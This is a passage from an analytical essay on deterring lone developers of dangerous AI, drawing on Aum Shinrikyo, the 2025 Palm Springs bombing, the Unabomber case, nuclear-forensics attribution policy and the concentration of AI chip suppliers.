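Weil accepts that some contributions to the danger are too indirect for a lawsuit. If a company publishes information that helps its rivals catch up, and one of them causes harm, the victims could not plausibly sue the first company. Victims probably also could not sue a researcher who published the cheap training method that Byrnes expects, even if thousands of strangers used it.

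### When nobody is left to punish

Weil also observes that nobody could sue over human extinction. No criminal courts would be left either, so the developer can work out in advance that his expected punishment for causing extinction is zero, whatever the legal penalty.

A developer who intends no harm would also die if his AI caused human extinction, and he presumably fears death at least as much as prison. Suppose he values his life at $10 million and puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 100,000. His expected loss is then $100, which is not enough to make him give up a project worth $2,000. He thinks extinction is too unlikely for the risk of his own death to deter him, and the threat of prison fails for the same reason.

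Even a correct estimate of the risk might not stop the developer, because he may count only his own life. If he valued it at $10 million and the true risk of killing everyone were 1 in 100,000, his expected loss would be only $100. At the same value per life, the expected loss to eight billion people would be $800 billion.

Only a penalty that comes before the catastrophe could deter the hobbyist. It might follow a near miss, as Weil proposes, or punish the training itself. If he regarded that penalty as equivalent to losing $1 million, a 1-in-500 chance of discovery would be enough to offset the $2,000 he hoped to gain. In practice the chance would have to be higher, since people may ignore small risks and courts may be reluctant to ruin someone who has not hurt anyone. Even Morris, who disabled computers across the country, received probation. If the hobbyist regarded the penalty as equivalent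 to losing only $50,000, the authorities would have to find more than one in 25 secret developers before anything went wrong.

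## Aum Shinrikyo: a group that expected the end of the world

In March 1995, members of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway. Aum was an apocalyptic group, meaning one that expects the end of the present world and may want to hasten it. Unlike Robert Tappan Morris, who never expected his worm to cause a disaster, Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, had been predicting one for years. He had also spent years hiding his crimes from the police, which suggests that the threat of punishment may have mattered to him, even though a leader who looks forward to catastrophe seems impossible to deter that way.

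### From a yoga studio to a private government

Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) give the fullest account of the group's inner workings in *オウム真理教*, the Japanese edition of a study for the Center for a New American Security. They interviewed former leaders, some on death row, and warn that these men had gaps in their memories and their own points of view.

Asahara opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984. At first he taught that 30,000 people could prevent the coming disaster by leaving ordinary life and reaching enlightenment. By 1988 he spoke of saving only his own followers. Aum had about 4,000 members at the end of 1989, including 390 monks and nuns, who had to give the group everything they owned. Several of its leaders had studied physics, chemistry or medicine. The group later organised itself into ministries, like a government.

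Aum's violence began with the cover-up of an accidental death. A member drowned during training in September 1988, and the leaders burned his body because news of the death might have harmed Aum's application for legal status as a religion. When a friend who knew about this decided to leave the group, Asahara had him strangled. He then taught that killing someone could save that person's soul from bad karma.

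In November 1989, Aum members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented followers' families, along with his wife and baby son. They left an Aum badge in the flat. The police visited Aum 16 days later, when Asahara and several others were in Germany. By then, Asahara had called the killers together, and an aide had read them the criminal law, under which they faced execution. Knowing the penalty gave each of them a reason to keep quiet about the others.

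That year, Asahara decided to hasten Armageddon. He first ran for parliament, reasoning that defeat would be a divine sign to go ahead, and won 1,783 of about half a million votes. Aum then turned to weapons of mass destruction. Its first biological attacks had so little effect that nobody noticed them. Before the subway attack, it had used or tried to use biological agents against six targets and chemical agents against eleven.

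### Matsumoto, Tokyo and the raid in between

On 27 June 1994, Aum members released sarin in a residential part of Matsumoto, a city in central Japan. The gas killed eight people and injured 140, according to the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*. Local police suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, a resident whose wife was in a coma from the gas, until Aum members confessed a year later.

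Other officers were closer to the truth. Takashi Kakimi, who ran the National Police Agency's criminal bureau at the time, published a book about the case in 2025. Nippon.com's review of it, *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, describes how the evidence accumulated. In early August, police learned that the victims included a judge hearing a lawsuit involving Aum, and that an Aum affiliate had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin. In September, they heard that fumes had killed plants near an Aum site in Yamanashi. On 16 November, the agency's laboratory found traces of sarin in the soil there.

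The police did not raid the site for another four months. Senior officials feared for the lives of the officers who would enter it. They also wanted to use Tokyo's experienced detectives, who had no jurisdiction because Aum had committed no known crime in the capital. The detectives gained jurisdiction at the end of February 1995, when members abducted Kiyoshi Kariya, a Tokyo notary's office manager, who died while they held him. The police then set the raid for 22 March.

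Asahara learned on 18 March that a raid was likely and ordered an attack, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. Someone may have warned him, since six of his followers served in the Tokyo police. On the morning of 20 March, five members released sarin on trains converging on Kasumigaseki, the government district. The Public Security Intelligence Agency counts 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured, while the Nippon.com review gives 14 dead.

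The police raided 25 Aum sites two days later and had arrested more than 400 members by mid-1996 (Jones and Libicki, *How Terrorist Groups End*, 2008). In February 2004, a court convicted Asahara in 13 cases and sentenced him to death, according to ICSA (2009), an association that studies cults. Japan executed him and 12 of his followers in July 2018.

### Why the threat of punishment failed

The mistake about Kono, a misidentification in Baliga and colleagues' sense, gave Aum some protection in the first weeks after Matsumoto. But senior officers had good reason to suspect Aum by August and laboratory evidence by November, so the mistake explains little of the delay after that. It also can't explain why the police had not stopped the group in the five years before Matsumoto.

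Caution towards a religious body better explains those earlier years. A 1951 law gave registered religions unusually strong protection from the state, in reaction to the military government's harsh suppression of religion before the Second World War. Aum won that status in August 1989, after harassing officials and threatening to sue Tokyo's governor. Jones and Libicki write that the police handled complaints about such groups carefully. The US National Academies also found that the police chose not to confront Aum even after evidence strongly implicated it in the Matsumoto attack.

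In his account of the last four months, Kakimi gives more weight to danger, jurisdiction and slow coordination, which could have delayed a raid on any well-armed group. He led the investigation and may prefer these explanations to timidity. But the police set a date for the raid soon after a crime in Tokyo, which suggests that jurisdiction was a real obstacle.

Researchers disagree about whether this leniency encouraged Aum. Philipp Bleek, who studied its biological weapons programme, concludes that the lack of consequences for its earlier actions emboldened the group. Danzig and colleagues found no example of the risk of punishment affecting Aum's commitment to its weapons. They suggest police inaction, recklessness and religious conviction as possible reasons. If Aum thought punishment was unlikely, its indifference is weak evidence of how it would have responded to a serious threat.

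Considerable evidence suggests that Asahara wanted a catastrophe. He predicted a war that would kill nine out of ten people in Japan's large cities, and documents seized after the Tokyo attack indicate that in 1994 he moved the predicted date forward to 1995. Jones and Libicki think Aum may have decided to start the war itself.

However, Asahara expected his followers to survive and build a better world, and he behaved like someone with a lot to lose. The men who murdered the Sakamotos buried the bodies in different prefectures. Aum disguised its chemical plant when it expected a search, and at his trial Asahara claimed that his followers had acted without his knowledge. He saw a very large benefit in the attack, but he still wanted to avoid punishment. A high enough chance of punishment might therefore have deterred him, at least before his first murders.

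By March 1995 it was too late for that, and the prospect of a raid made an attack more urgent. Suppose a group values a fully prepared attack at 100 and a rushed one at 30. It will wait as long as it thinks the chance of a raid before it is ready is below 70%. News that the police are coming within days raises that chance far above the threshold, so the group attacks at once. A harsher penalty would not have deterred Asahara, because he already faced execution for the murders of 1989.

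The evidence for this explanation is mainly the timing. The World Religions and Spirituality Project says only that Asahara "probably" wanted to cause chaos and avert the raid. Danzig and colleagues also conclude that the coming raid triggered the attack, but add that a fully prepared attack would have been far more destructive. Some months earlier, Aum had destroyed purer sarin because it feared discovery. Police pressure thus brought the attack forward and reduced the number of deaths.

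The risk is that a group that learns of a raid can act before the police arrive. Aum had about four days' warning and needed only two to act. A developer with a finished AI could publish its weights or set it to work while officers were at the door, so police would have to cut off his computers before he knew they were coming.

### When the penalty is no loss

Asahara wanted to outlive the catastrophe, but some attackers might not want to. Becker's condition, p × F > b, assumes that the punishment, F, is a loss to the offender. If someone doesn't care whether he lives or goes to prison, F is zero, so p × F is zero even if he is certain to be caught. If he sees execution as martyrdom, F is negative, and a higher chance of being caught or a harsher sentence makes the attack more attractive to him.

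Trager and Zagorcheva (2005/06) reach the same limit in *Deterring Terrorism* by treating deterrence as a bargain. Each side holds back from doing its worst because both prefer some other outcome. If one side wants exactly what the other fears, no such outcome exists, and Trager and Zagorcheva accept that nobody can deter a highly motivated attacker of this kind.

An omnicidal actor, someone who wants to kill everyone or to end all life, is the extreme case. The philosopher Émile Torres has asked who would press a button that destroyed the world, and distinguishes several types by their motives:

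- Apocalyptic believers think the world has to end before a better one can begin.
- Some radical environmentalists regard humanity as a disease of the planet.
- Some people conclude on moral grounds that ending all life would be right because it would end all suffering.
- Idiosyncratic actors, such as some school shooters, hate humanity for reasons of their own.

Their motives affect which weapons they would use. An environmentalist who wanted other species to flourish would not want a weapon that killed them too, while someone who wanted to end all suffering would have to kill animals as well. Someone who believed in a prophecy might reject a method that did not fit it. Asahara belongs only partly to the first type, because he planned for survivors.

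In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result. He argues that human motives vary so widely that any large population will include a few such people. Hardly any of them can do much damage at present, but Bostrom worries about a technology that would let individuals devastate civilisation, because even a tiny residual would then make devastation very likely.

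### How many people might be beyond deterrence

Suppose that 30,000 people could build a dangerous AI and that one in 10,000 of them would attack whatever the penalty. The expected number of attackers is three. If the 30,000 are independent of one another, the chance that there is at least one attacker is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate.

| Share beyond deterrence | Expected number among 30,000 | Chance of at least one |
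|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 3% |

The chance would stay below 5% only if the rate were under about one in 585,000. Attackers may also fail. If each had a 10% chance of success, a rate of one in 10,000 would give a 26% chance of at least one successful attack.

Nobody seems to have measured the true rate. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) divide the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, their success rate and their severity. They judge whether each is likely to rise, but deliberately do not estimate by how much.

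Bleek's brief counts only two known efforts outside governments to make biological weapons and spread them through the air, Aum's and the 2001 anthrax letters. Jones and Libicki studied 648 terrorist groups that existed between 1968 and 2006. If Aum were the only one that tried to end the world, the rate would be one in 648. But all of these groups had already turned to violence, so the rate among people who merely have the technical skill is probably much lower. Trager and Zagorcheva think that, from the American point of view, only parts of al-Qaida were both fanatically motivated and completely opposed to compromise.

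Aum's fame can make such groups seem more common than they are. *Globally Aum* (Reader, 2012) describes how Aum became the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism for security services, and still appeared in their training manuals after the September 2001 attacks.

But a count of attempts leaves out people who would like to end the world and lack the means to try. They may far outnumber known attackers, and cheap AI might give them the means. One determined attacker can also try repeatedly. If there had been an independent 10% chance of a catastrophe at each of Aum's 17 earlier targets, the chance of at least one catastrophe would have been 83%.

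### Financiers, technicians and doubters

The calculation treats each attacker as one person making one decision, but large attacks have usually needed many people. In 2002, Paul Davis and Brian Jenkins of RAND described a terrorist system as including leaders, lieutenants, financiers, logisticians, foot soldiers, sympathisers and religious figures. They considered deterrence "too limiting and too naïve" a concept for the war on terrorism, but threats might still work against some of the people on their list.

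Trager and Zagorcheva take up that suggestion, arguing that a financier may share a group's aims and still care about his house and his freedom. A state that can't frighten the group's leader may therefore be able to cut off the group's money by threatening its financiers. Investigators can't find every financier before an attack, but a reputation for tracing them after major attacks may discourage others from giving.

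They also recommend punishing the early stages of a plot, when success is still uncertain. Suppose a helper values a successful attack at 1,000. On the day of the attack, when it has a 90% chance of success, only an expected penalty above 900 would stop him. When the plot is just beginning and has a 5% chance of success, an expected penalty above 50 is enough. Early stages are harder to detect, but the lower threshold can make up for that.

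A state can also threaten a group's political aims. In 1996, after Israel had bombarded southern Lebanon without breaking the armed movement Hezbollah, the two sides agreed that Hezbollah would stop attacking targets inside Israel and Israel would stop attacking Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva report that the agreement had mostly held when they wrote. It depended on Hezbollah having goals in Lebanon that it did not want to put at risk. A group with no such goals may appear deterred when it is only preparing a larger attack.

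Their last reply is that denial, for instance through fortified embassies and reinforced cockpit doors, can have some effect on every kind of group.

Aum's history supports these replies only in part. The group had doubters, such as the doctor Tomomasa Nakagawa, who became nervous and depressed after helping to murder the Sakamotos. Asahara had him locked for a month in a cell barely long enough to lie down in, with videos of sermons playing day and night, and Nakagawa said he came out trusting Asahara more. The group killed other members who would not obey. Doubters have more reason to fear their leader than the state when the leader can punish them more quickly and surely.

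Members with doubts can help the police even if the law does not frighten them into leaving. One follower tipped off the police about the Sakamoto case, and the Nippon.com review suggests that a determined investigation then might have prevented the later killings. Another of the murderers fled with $1.5 million of Aum's money and bargained with Asahara over his silence, so prosecutors might have been able to offer him a better deal.

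Aum did not give up after repeated failures. Danzig and colleagues describe accidents, wasted money and years of failed biological attacks, after which the group moved on to chemical weapons. Bleek agrees that failure did not dissuade the group. But practical obstacles did limit the harm, and none of the biological attacks is known to have killed anyone.

Arrests, rather than fear of arrest, ended Aum's terrorism. Of the 268 groups in Jones and Libicki's data that ended without splintering, 40% ended through policing and 43% by moving into ordinary politics. Arrests also work against people who cannot be frightened, because arrest takes away their freedom to act. The police stopped Aum this way only after the subway attack.

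### When AI replaces the helpers

About 100 followers helped build and run Aum's chemical plant. If each had an independent 2% chance of going to the police, the chance that at least one would was 87%. Someone working alone might have a 2% chance or less of reporting himself. Aum's followers watched one another, so the group's true figure was probably lower than 87%, but a large plot still gives police many more chances to find out than a single person does.

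AI could also ease a problem that secrecy caused for Aum. The leaders gave the weapons work to a few trusted members, some of whom lacked the right training, and could not openly recruit outside experts. When something failed, they struggled to get a second opinion. An attacker with a capable AI could get expert help without letting anyone else into the secret. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI planning to combine the adaptability of human guidance with the security of working alone, making both attempted and successful attacks more likely. They think physical obstacles will still limit the severity of these attacks, but those obstacles would offer less protection against an attack carried out through computers.

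If Byrnes is right that general AI could be trained on a gaming card, its developer would not need a financier. He would not need technicians either if existing AI tools could do their work. Davis and Jenkins's list would then shrink to the leader, whom a state is least likely to deter. A home developer might also have no organisation to infiltrate, as was the case with the Palm Springs bomber of 2025.

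The advice to punish early stages would still apply to a developer working alone. A training run that might take months and might not work is like the beginning of a plot, when even a committed attacker could decide that the risk was not worthwhile. A developer who felt he had nothing to lose would go ahead anyway, so the police would have to find the run and stop it. Since he would have no accomplice who could inform on him, they would need some other sign of what he was doing.

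Denial also works against attackers who have no helpers. Suppose better defences cut each attacker's chance of success from 10% to 1%. With three attackers expected among the 30,000 capable people, the chance of at least one success would fall from 26% to about 3%, even if none of them was deterred. If each attacker could try many times, as Aum did, the defences would have to be much better.

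## The 2025 Palm Springs bombing: a lone attacker who wanted life to end

In May 2025, a 25-year-old man who believed that nobody should create life bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the explosion. At most one other person helped him, whereas Aum Shinrikyo needed about 100 people to build and run its chemical plant. No court could punish the bomber afterwards, so the best chance of stopping him was for someone to notice his plans and tell the police.

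### The attack and the alleged supplier

Guy Edward Bartkus lived in Twentynine Palms, a town about an hour's drive from the clinic. On Saturday 17 May he set off a car bomb at the clinic, killing himself and injuring four other people, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. The blast badly damaged the building, but the clinic was closed at the time and its stored embryos survived.

Attribution was much faster than in the anthrax case, where investigators took about six years to settle on a suspect. A day after the bombing, Hernandez (2025), in *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died*, reported that investigators had named Bartkus and believed he was the one person killed. Bartkus had set up a website with recordings in which he appeared to take responsibility.

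Prosecutors soon charged a second man, 32-year-old Daniel Park of Washington State. According to the Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, Park shipped Bartkus about 180 pounds of a chemical that can be used in explosives, then stayed with him for two weeks in January and February 2025, and paid for another 90 pounds days before the bombing. The two had met in online forums for people who oppose procreation, according to *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025).

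Three days before Park's visit, Bartkus asked an AI chat program about explosives. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the case, but it is unclear how much the program contributed. Park had been buying the chemical since October 2022, and investigators found handwritten notes on explosives at his home, so the two men may not have needed an AI's help.

The conversation is better evidence of how much an AI company's records can reveal. It took place almost four months before the attack, and the FBI said afterwards that it had not been aware of Bartkus. If the company had noticed and reported the questions, police might have had time to visit him. But students, miners and novelists also ask about explosives, and a model running on Bartkus's own computer would have left no record with any company.

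### Two suspects and no trial

Bartkus wrote on his website that suicide was his main reason for the attack. The threat of prison does not deter someone who welcomes death, as the calculation for Aum's most extreme counterparts showed. Bartkus's death also left nobody to put on trial.

Park seems to have had more to lose. He flew to Europe four days after the bombing, and Polish authorities detained him on 30 May and later deported him. The charge of supporting terrorists carried up to 15 years in prison. If the allegations were true, his flight suggests he feared punishment, although this had not kept him from helping. He may have thought nobody would trace the shipments to him, or he may not have known what Bartkus planned to do with them.

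No court ever decided the case against Park, because he died by suicide in a federal detention centre in Los Angeles on 24 June 2025, three weeks after his arrest, according to the Kent Reporter's *Kent man charged in fertility clinic bombing died by suicide*. Still, the authorities had been able to find him, bring him back from another country and hold him for trial, so the threat of punishment could in principle have deterred a supplier like him and kept the material from Bartkus.

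### Opposing birth and wanting death

Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence. Its best-known defender is the South African philosopher David Benatar, who set out the case in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He argues that pain and pleasure are not symmetrical. If a person never exists, the absence of pain is good even though nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody is deprived. Benatar concludes that never existing has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage, so creating someone always harms that person.

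Many philosophers reject the asymmetry because they don't see how a missing pain can be good for someone who never exists if a missing pleasure can't be bad for him.

Benatar's argument does not support violence. He distinguishes a life worth starting from a life worth continuing, because people who already exist have an interest in going on living, and he regards death as a further harm to them. He would welcome human extinction if it happened because people stopped having children, but he objects to killing people to bring it about.

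Two views are more extreme than this. Promortalism holds that it is better for people to die than to go on living. Efilism, named after "life" spelled backwards, extends the objection to all sentient creatures, and some of its supporters would accept forced extinction. Bartkus called himself a promortalist. In one recording he described himself as "anti-life", and he complained that nobody had asked for his consent before he was born. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that a website apparently connected to the bombing also carried a call for a war against "pro-lifers". An antinatalist can share his complaint about consent and still think it monstrous to bomb strangers, because they have not consented to being bombed.

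After the attack, Reddit banned its efilism forum, which had more than 10,000 members and which Bartkus had mentioned in his writings. If he was the only member to attack anyone, the rate was below one in 10,000, even in a group formed around the idea that life should end. This figure is very rough because many members were probably just curious and others might still act. It also counts only people who attacked with the means they had, and Bartkus, who objected to life in general, was able to damage one clinic and the buildings around it.

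### The FBI's new category

The FBI said that Bartkus had "nihilistic ideations", and since March 2025 it has categorized such people as "nihilistic violent extremists". FBI director Kash Patel told a Senate committee in 2026 that these extremists act mainly out of hatred of society and a desire to make it collapse through indiscriminate chaos. He named them, along with anarchists, as the greatest domestic extremist threat.

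The number of cases has grown quickly. The FBI's deputy director told Congress on 18 November that the bureau had more than 1,474 pending cases, up about 85% that year, according to the news agency report *US* (IANS, 2026). That would imply roughly 800 at the start of 2026. But in the podcast interview *I'm angry that I exist* (Beck, Hughes and Ware, 2026), whose title comes from one of Bartkus's recordings, Hughes put the number of active investigations at 425 in early March. The two figures probably count different things.

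Few of these investigations seem to concern people who want to end all life. According to Hughes, the FBI now uses the term mostly for online networks such as 764, whose members blackmail children into harming themselves, and for a subculture that celebrates school shooters. His research centre counted 35 federal arrests linked to 764 over about a year, and most of the charges were for child exploitation. Someone who abuses children to gain status in a chat group expects to go on living and has good reason to fear prison. The 1,474 cases are therefore a poor measure of how many people cannot be deterred.

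The school shooters resemble Bartkus more. Ware listed four recent attacks by people from that subculture, and the attacker died by suicide in each, so prosecutors had nobody to charge. Just Security's *Nihilistic Violent Extremism* quotes the terrorism scholar Simon Purdue, who argues that nihilism weakens the instinct for self-preservation that holds many extremists back.

Klippenstein criticizes the category in *Trump Agencies Fight War on Nihilism*, calling the term a euphemism that shifts attention away from right-wing violence. A Wisconsin teenager accused of murdering his parents, one of the first people court documents described with the term, had written of saving "the white race". *Pre-Teen Terrorists*, also by Klippenstein, adds that many of the people involved are minors, some former victims of the same networks, and that terrorism normally means violence with a political aim.

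Writing in Just Security, Ware accepts some of this but considers the claim of a political motive overstated, since officials had been describing attackers with no clear ideology for years. Ware also thinks a shared term helps agencies work together, and gives the example of the 17-year-old who murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, England, in 2024. People had referred him to Britain's counter-extremism programme several times, but he fitted none of the usual ideologies and no one stopped him. Bartkus, by contrast, had a definite belief and chose a target to match, so he fits the FBI's category imperfectly.

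### What other people knew

Bartkus's relatives knew that he and Park were "running experiments" in the garage, but they did not contact the authorities. The Palm Springs police chief said that people in the chat rooms Bartkus used must also have known something, according to *FBI*, an item on FEDagent, a news site for federal officers.

Researchers call it leakage when an attacker reveals a plan to others before carrying it out. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied it among 119 lone-actor terrorists in the United States and Europe. They coded each person's background and behaviour from sources such as news reports and court records. The sample included isolated pairs, so Bartkus would have qualified even with Park's help.

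Most of these attackers worked alone, but in 82% of the cases other people knew about the grievance behind the plot, and in 79% they knew about the attacker's extremist beliefs. In 64%, the attacker had told family or friends that he intended to do something of the kind.

Newer research supports this. In 2018, Bart Schuurman and colleagues examined how 55 lone actors prepared and found that they were generally bad at secrecy, often giving themselves away months or even years ahead. In a 2019 study of 52 American attackers, the FBI found that almost all had written or recorded something meant for others.

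These figures probably overstate how much a careful attacker would reveal, because careful attackers are underrepresented in them, as they are in the records of AI-run intrusions. After an attack, friends may also read a threat into a remark they ignored at the time. Many of these attackers told someone and still went ahead, so leakage alone did not prevent their attacks.

It is hard to know which remarks to take seriously. Suppose ten people are planning attacks and six of them tell somebody. If another 6,000 people say similar things without meaning them, only about one in 1,000 such remarks comes from a real attacker. Relatives can judge these remarks better than strangers can because they know what is normal for the person and can see what he is doing. For example, they may notice that someone who talks about ending life also has explosives in the garage, which makes the remark more worrying.

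### A brother who recognised the writing

One secretive person can stay hidden for years. Theodore Kaczynski, the former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber, posted or planted 16 bombs between 1978 and 1995, killing three people and injuring 23. He lived alone in a cabin in Montana and had no accomplices. The FBI's task force grew to more than 150 full-time staff without identifying him.

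In 1995 Theodore Kaczynski demanded that newspapers print his 35,000-word essay against industrial society, and promised to stop killing if they did. The FBI supported publication, hoping a reader would recognise the author, and The Washington Post printed the essay that September. Thousands of people suggested suspects, including Kaczynski's brother David. David's wife had first raised the possibility that Theodore was the author, and David found ideas and phrases in the essay that he knew from Theodore's letters. He gave investigators some of Theodore's older writings to compare with it, and agents arrested Theodore in April 1996.

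The tip was useful because investigators could check it against an essay written decades earlier. Without that match, it would have been one of thousands of suggestions, almost as hard to handle as the thousand anthrax suspects. Language models that compare writing styles might now find such a match without a brother's help, if the attacker has published something under his own name.

Kaczynski was caught because he wanted people to read his explanation of his attacks. Bartkus, who did not try to escape, also explained himself in public, though the two had little else in common. Kaczynski's explanation ended a series of attacks, but Bartkus's came too late to save the clinic. If an attacker's first attack is catastrophic, there might be no later ones to prevent.

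Harsh penalties may also make relatives less willing to inform on an attacker. David Kaczynski feared that his brother would be executed, and prosecutors did seek the death penalty before agreeing to a life sentence. Other relatives in his position might stay silent. Suppose an attacker can be caught only if a relative informs on him. If the penalty is prison, which he regards as a loss of 1,000, and 30% of relatives would inform, his expected loss is 300. If the penalty is death, which he regards as a loss of 1,500, but only 15% would inform, his expected loss falls to 225, so the heavier sentence deters him less.

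### How group size affects secrecy

Suppose each member of a plot independently has a 10% chance of informing. The plot stays secret only if nobody informs, which has a probability of 0.9ⁿ for a group of n people. That is 81% for two people and about 0.5% for 50.

| People in the plot | Stays secret if each has a 1% chance of informing | Stays secret if each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
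| 2 | 98% | 81% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5% |

The assumption of independence matters a great deal for large groups. Suppose half of all groups control their members so tightly that nobody informs, while in the other half each member has a 20% chance of informing. The average member's chance is still 10%, but a group of 50 now stays secret about half the time. Aum, which locked up doubters and killed some of them, was closer to the first kind. An informant also achieves nothing if the police do not act on the tip, as happened after the Sakamoto murders.

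Larger groups also give police other opportunities. In December 2025, FBI agents arrested four members of an anti-government group in the Mojave Desert, where they had gone to build and test bombs for New Year's Eve. The Department of Justice said they had not yet made a working device. Fox News quotes Patel as saying that the FBI had used "covert platforms" to detect plotters online and in person, apparently including these four. A group that communicates and recruits is more likely to let in an undercover agent by mistake than two friends in a garage, who have less reason to admit a stranger.

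Secrecy depends on how many people know about a plot, whether or not they take part. If a lone attacker tells five friends, and each has a 10% chance of going to the police, there is a 59% chance that his plot stays secret. He is then easier to catch than two attackers who tell nobody else.

A capable AI could let one person do what once took a group of 50. In the example, out of 1,000 plots that each needed 50 people, about five would stay secret. If one person could carry out each plot with an AI, about 900 would stay secret. This is because each attacker would need to trust fewer people, and it would hold even if the AI made no one more violent or better at hiding.

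More plots might also begin, because a developer with general AI would not need allies. Someone who wants life to end has trouble finding 49 others who agree, and searching for them may attract the police. In March 2025 Park posted in an antinatalist forum, looking for people near him who would join protests or other events, but nobody replied publicly. Until now, a person with such views who could not find allies could usually carry out only a small attack, if any.

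He might still give himself away by talking. Training could take months, long enough for the careless remarks that Schuurman and colleagues describe, and he might want people to know why he was doing it. But if he expected nobody to survive, he would have no reason to leave an explanation. His family would also have less to notice than Bartkus's relatives, who did not report experiments with chemicals in their garage. A computer running day and night in a bedroom would look much more ordinary.

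## Punishing suppliers and secret training: from nuclear material to AI chips

The man accused of supplying the Palm Springs bomber could still be punished, even though the bomber himself could not. When an attacker is hidden, dead or indifferent to punishment, a state can still threaten the people who supply such attackers. These threats work only if suppliers have something to lose and expect investigators to trace what they supplied. Since 2006, the United States has relied partly on such threats to deter nuclear terrorism. Governments could similarly threaten the companies and countries that a secret AI developer depends on.

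### Tracing a bomb to its source

Terrorists could hardly make highly enriched uranium or plutonium themselves, so they would have to get the material, or a finished bomb, from a state. *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (Litwak, 2016) counts nine countries with nuclear weapons and 26 with weapons-grade material in civilian stocks. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, President George W. Bush said the United States would hold it accountable if it passed weapons or material to terrorists. In February 2008 his national security adviser extended the threat to any state or group that helped terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. The Obama administration kept the policy.

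The threat depends on nuclear forensics, the analysis of nuclear material to find out where it came from. Analysts measure the material's proportions of isotopes, its impurities and its products of radioactive decay, which can indicate what kind of plant made it and when it was last purified. They then look for a match among the known characteristics, or signatures, of each country's stocks.

Levi (2008), in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, judged that the United States was already fairly good at attributing nuclear material after about two decades of investment. But its database of signatures was incomplete, and other countries would have to help fill it. He considered near-perfect attribution an unreasonable goal.

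The small number of possible suppliers makes up for some of this. If all 26 countries were equally likely sources, and the evidence were 100 times more likely if one particular country was the source than if any other was, there would be an 80% chance that it was the source. The same evidence against one of 10,000 home developers would give only a 1% chance. International Security's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a summary of Lieber and Press's work on attribution rates, says that investigators who had identified the terrorists could easily trace them to a state sponsor.

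Even a perfect match would show only where the material came from. Levi thinks investigators could almost never be certain whether a country's leaders had handed it over or a thief had taken it.

### Whether to punish carelessness

Some American politicians wanted to punish states in both cases. Joe Biden, then a senator, wrote in 2007 that the United States should hold a country accountable for "willfully neglecting" to secure its nuclear material. The hope was that Russia and Pakistan would guard their stocks better if they feared the consequences of a theft.

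Levi argues that this threat would do more harm than good. Russia and Pakistan already had terrorists of their own to fear, and a bomb in Moscow or Islamabad would hurt them more than any likely American response. Nobody would believe the United States would attack Russia over a theft. The threat would also discourage both countries from letting American experts into their nuclear sites, because what the experts learned there could later help prove a country's guilt.

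His most important objection is that the threat of retaliation can discourage a government from reporting missing material. Suppose terrorists have a 40% chance of using the material if the government keeps quiet and a 10% chance if it raises the alarm. The government regards American retaliation as a loss of 1,000. If investigators have only a 20% chance of tracing the material, the expected loss from keeping quiet is 80. Raising the alarm identifies the source for certain, so the expected loss is 100, and a government that cared only about retaliation would keep quiet. A promise not to punish countries that report a theft would reduce the loss from reporting to zero.

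Levi makes an exception for North Korea, the one country he thought might deliberately sell a weapon. International inspectors had collected a lot of information about its plutonium, so it had less chance of hiding a theft. In the example, if the chance of tracing the material were 90%, staying silent would carry an expected loss of 360, and even a government that faced punishment would do better to report the theft. Levi would therefore threaten to retaliate against North Korea on compelling but imperfect evidence, whether or not its leaders had approved the transfer.

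Litwak is more willing than Levi to keep negligent states worried. He notes that the phrase "fully accountable" does not commit the United States to any particular response, and thinks that fear of a response might lead countries to guard their material better. But he accepts that too much emphasis on punishment makes countries less willing to cooperate on security, a tension he says governments can manage but not resolve. He and Levi also disagree about North Korea. Litwak would state explicitly that a deliberate transfer could lead the United States to overthrow the regime, while Levi would stop short of that, so that its leaders still had a reason to help recover any other weapons they had sold.

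Pakistan's history supports Levi's doubts about whether punishment would follow. A. Q. Khan's network supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya with equipment or designs for enriching uranium, and received about $100 million from Libya alone. American and British intelligence uncovered the trade. Pakistan's president denied that officials had taken part, but many specialists doubted him. According to Litwak, the Bush administration needed Pakistan's help against terrorism and evidently decided not to impose sanctions.

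Binding rules might make such decisions depend less on the politics of the moment. Morgan argues in *Non-State Actors, Nuclear Next Use, and Deterrence* that a strong international legal framework could help deter people who assist nuclear terrorists, though the terrorists would still be very hard to deter.

### Chip sellers

There are even fewer makers of AI chips than countries with nuclear material. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from MIRI, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to producing them. These companies are easy to find and have a lot to lose.

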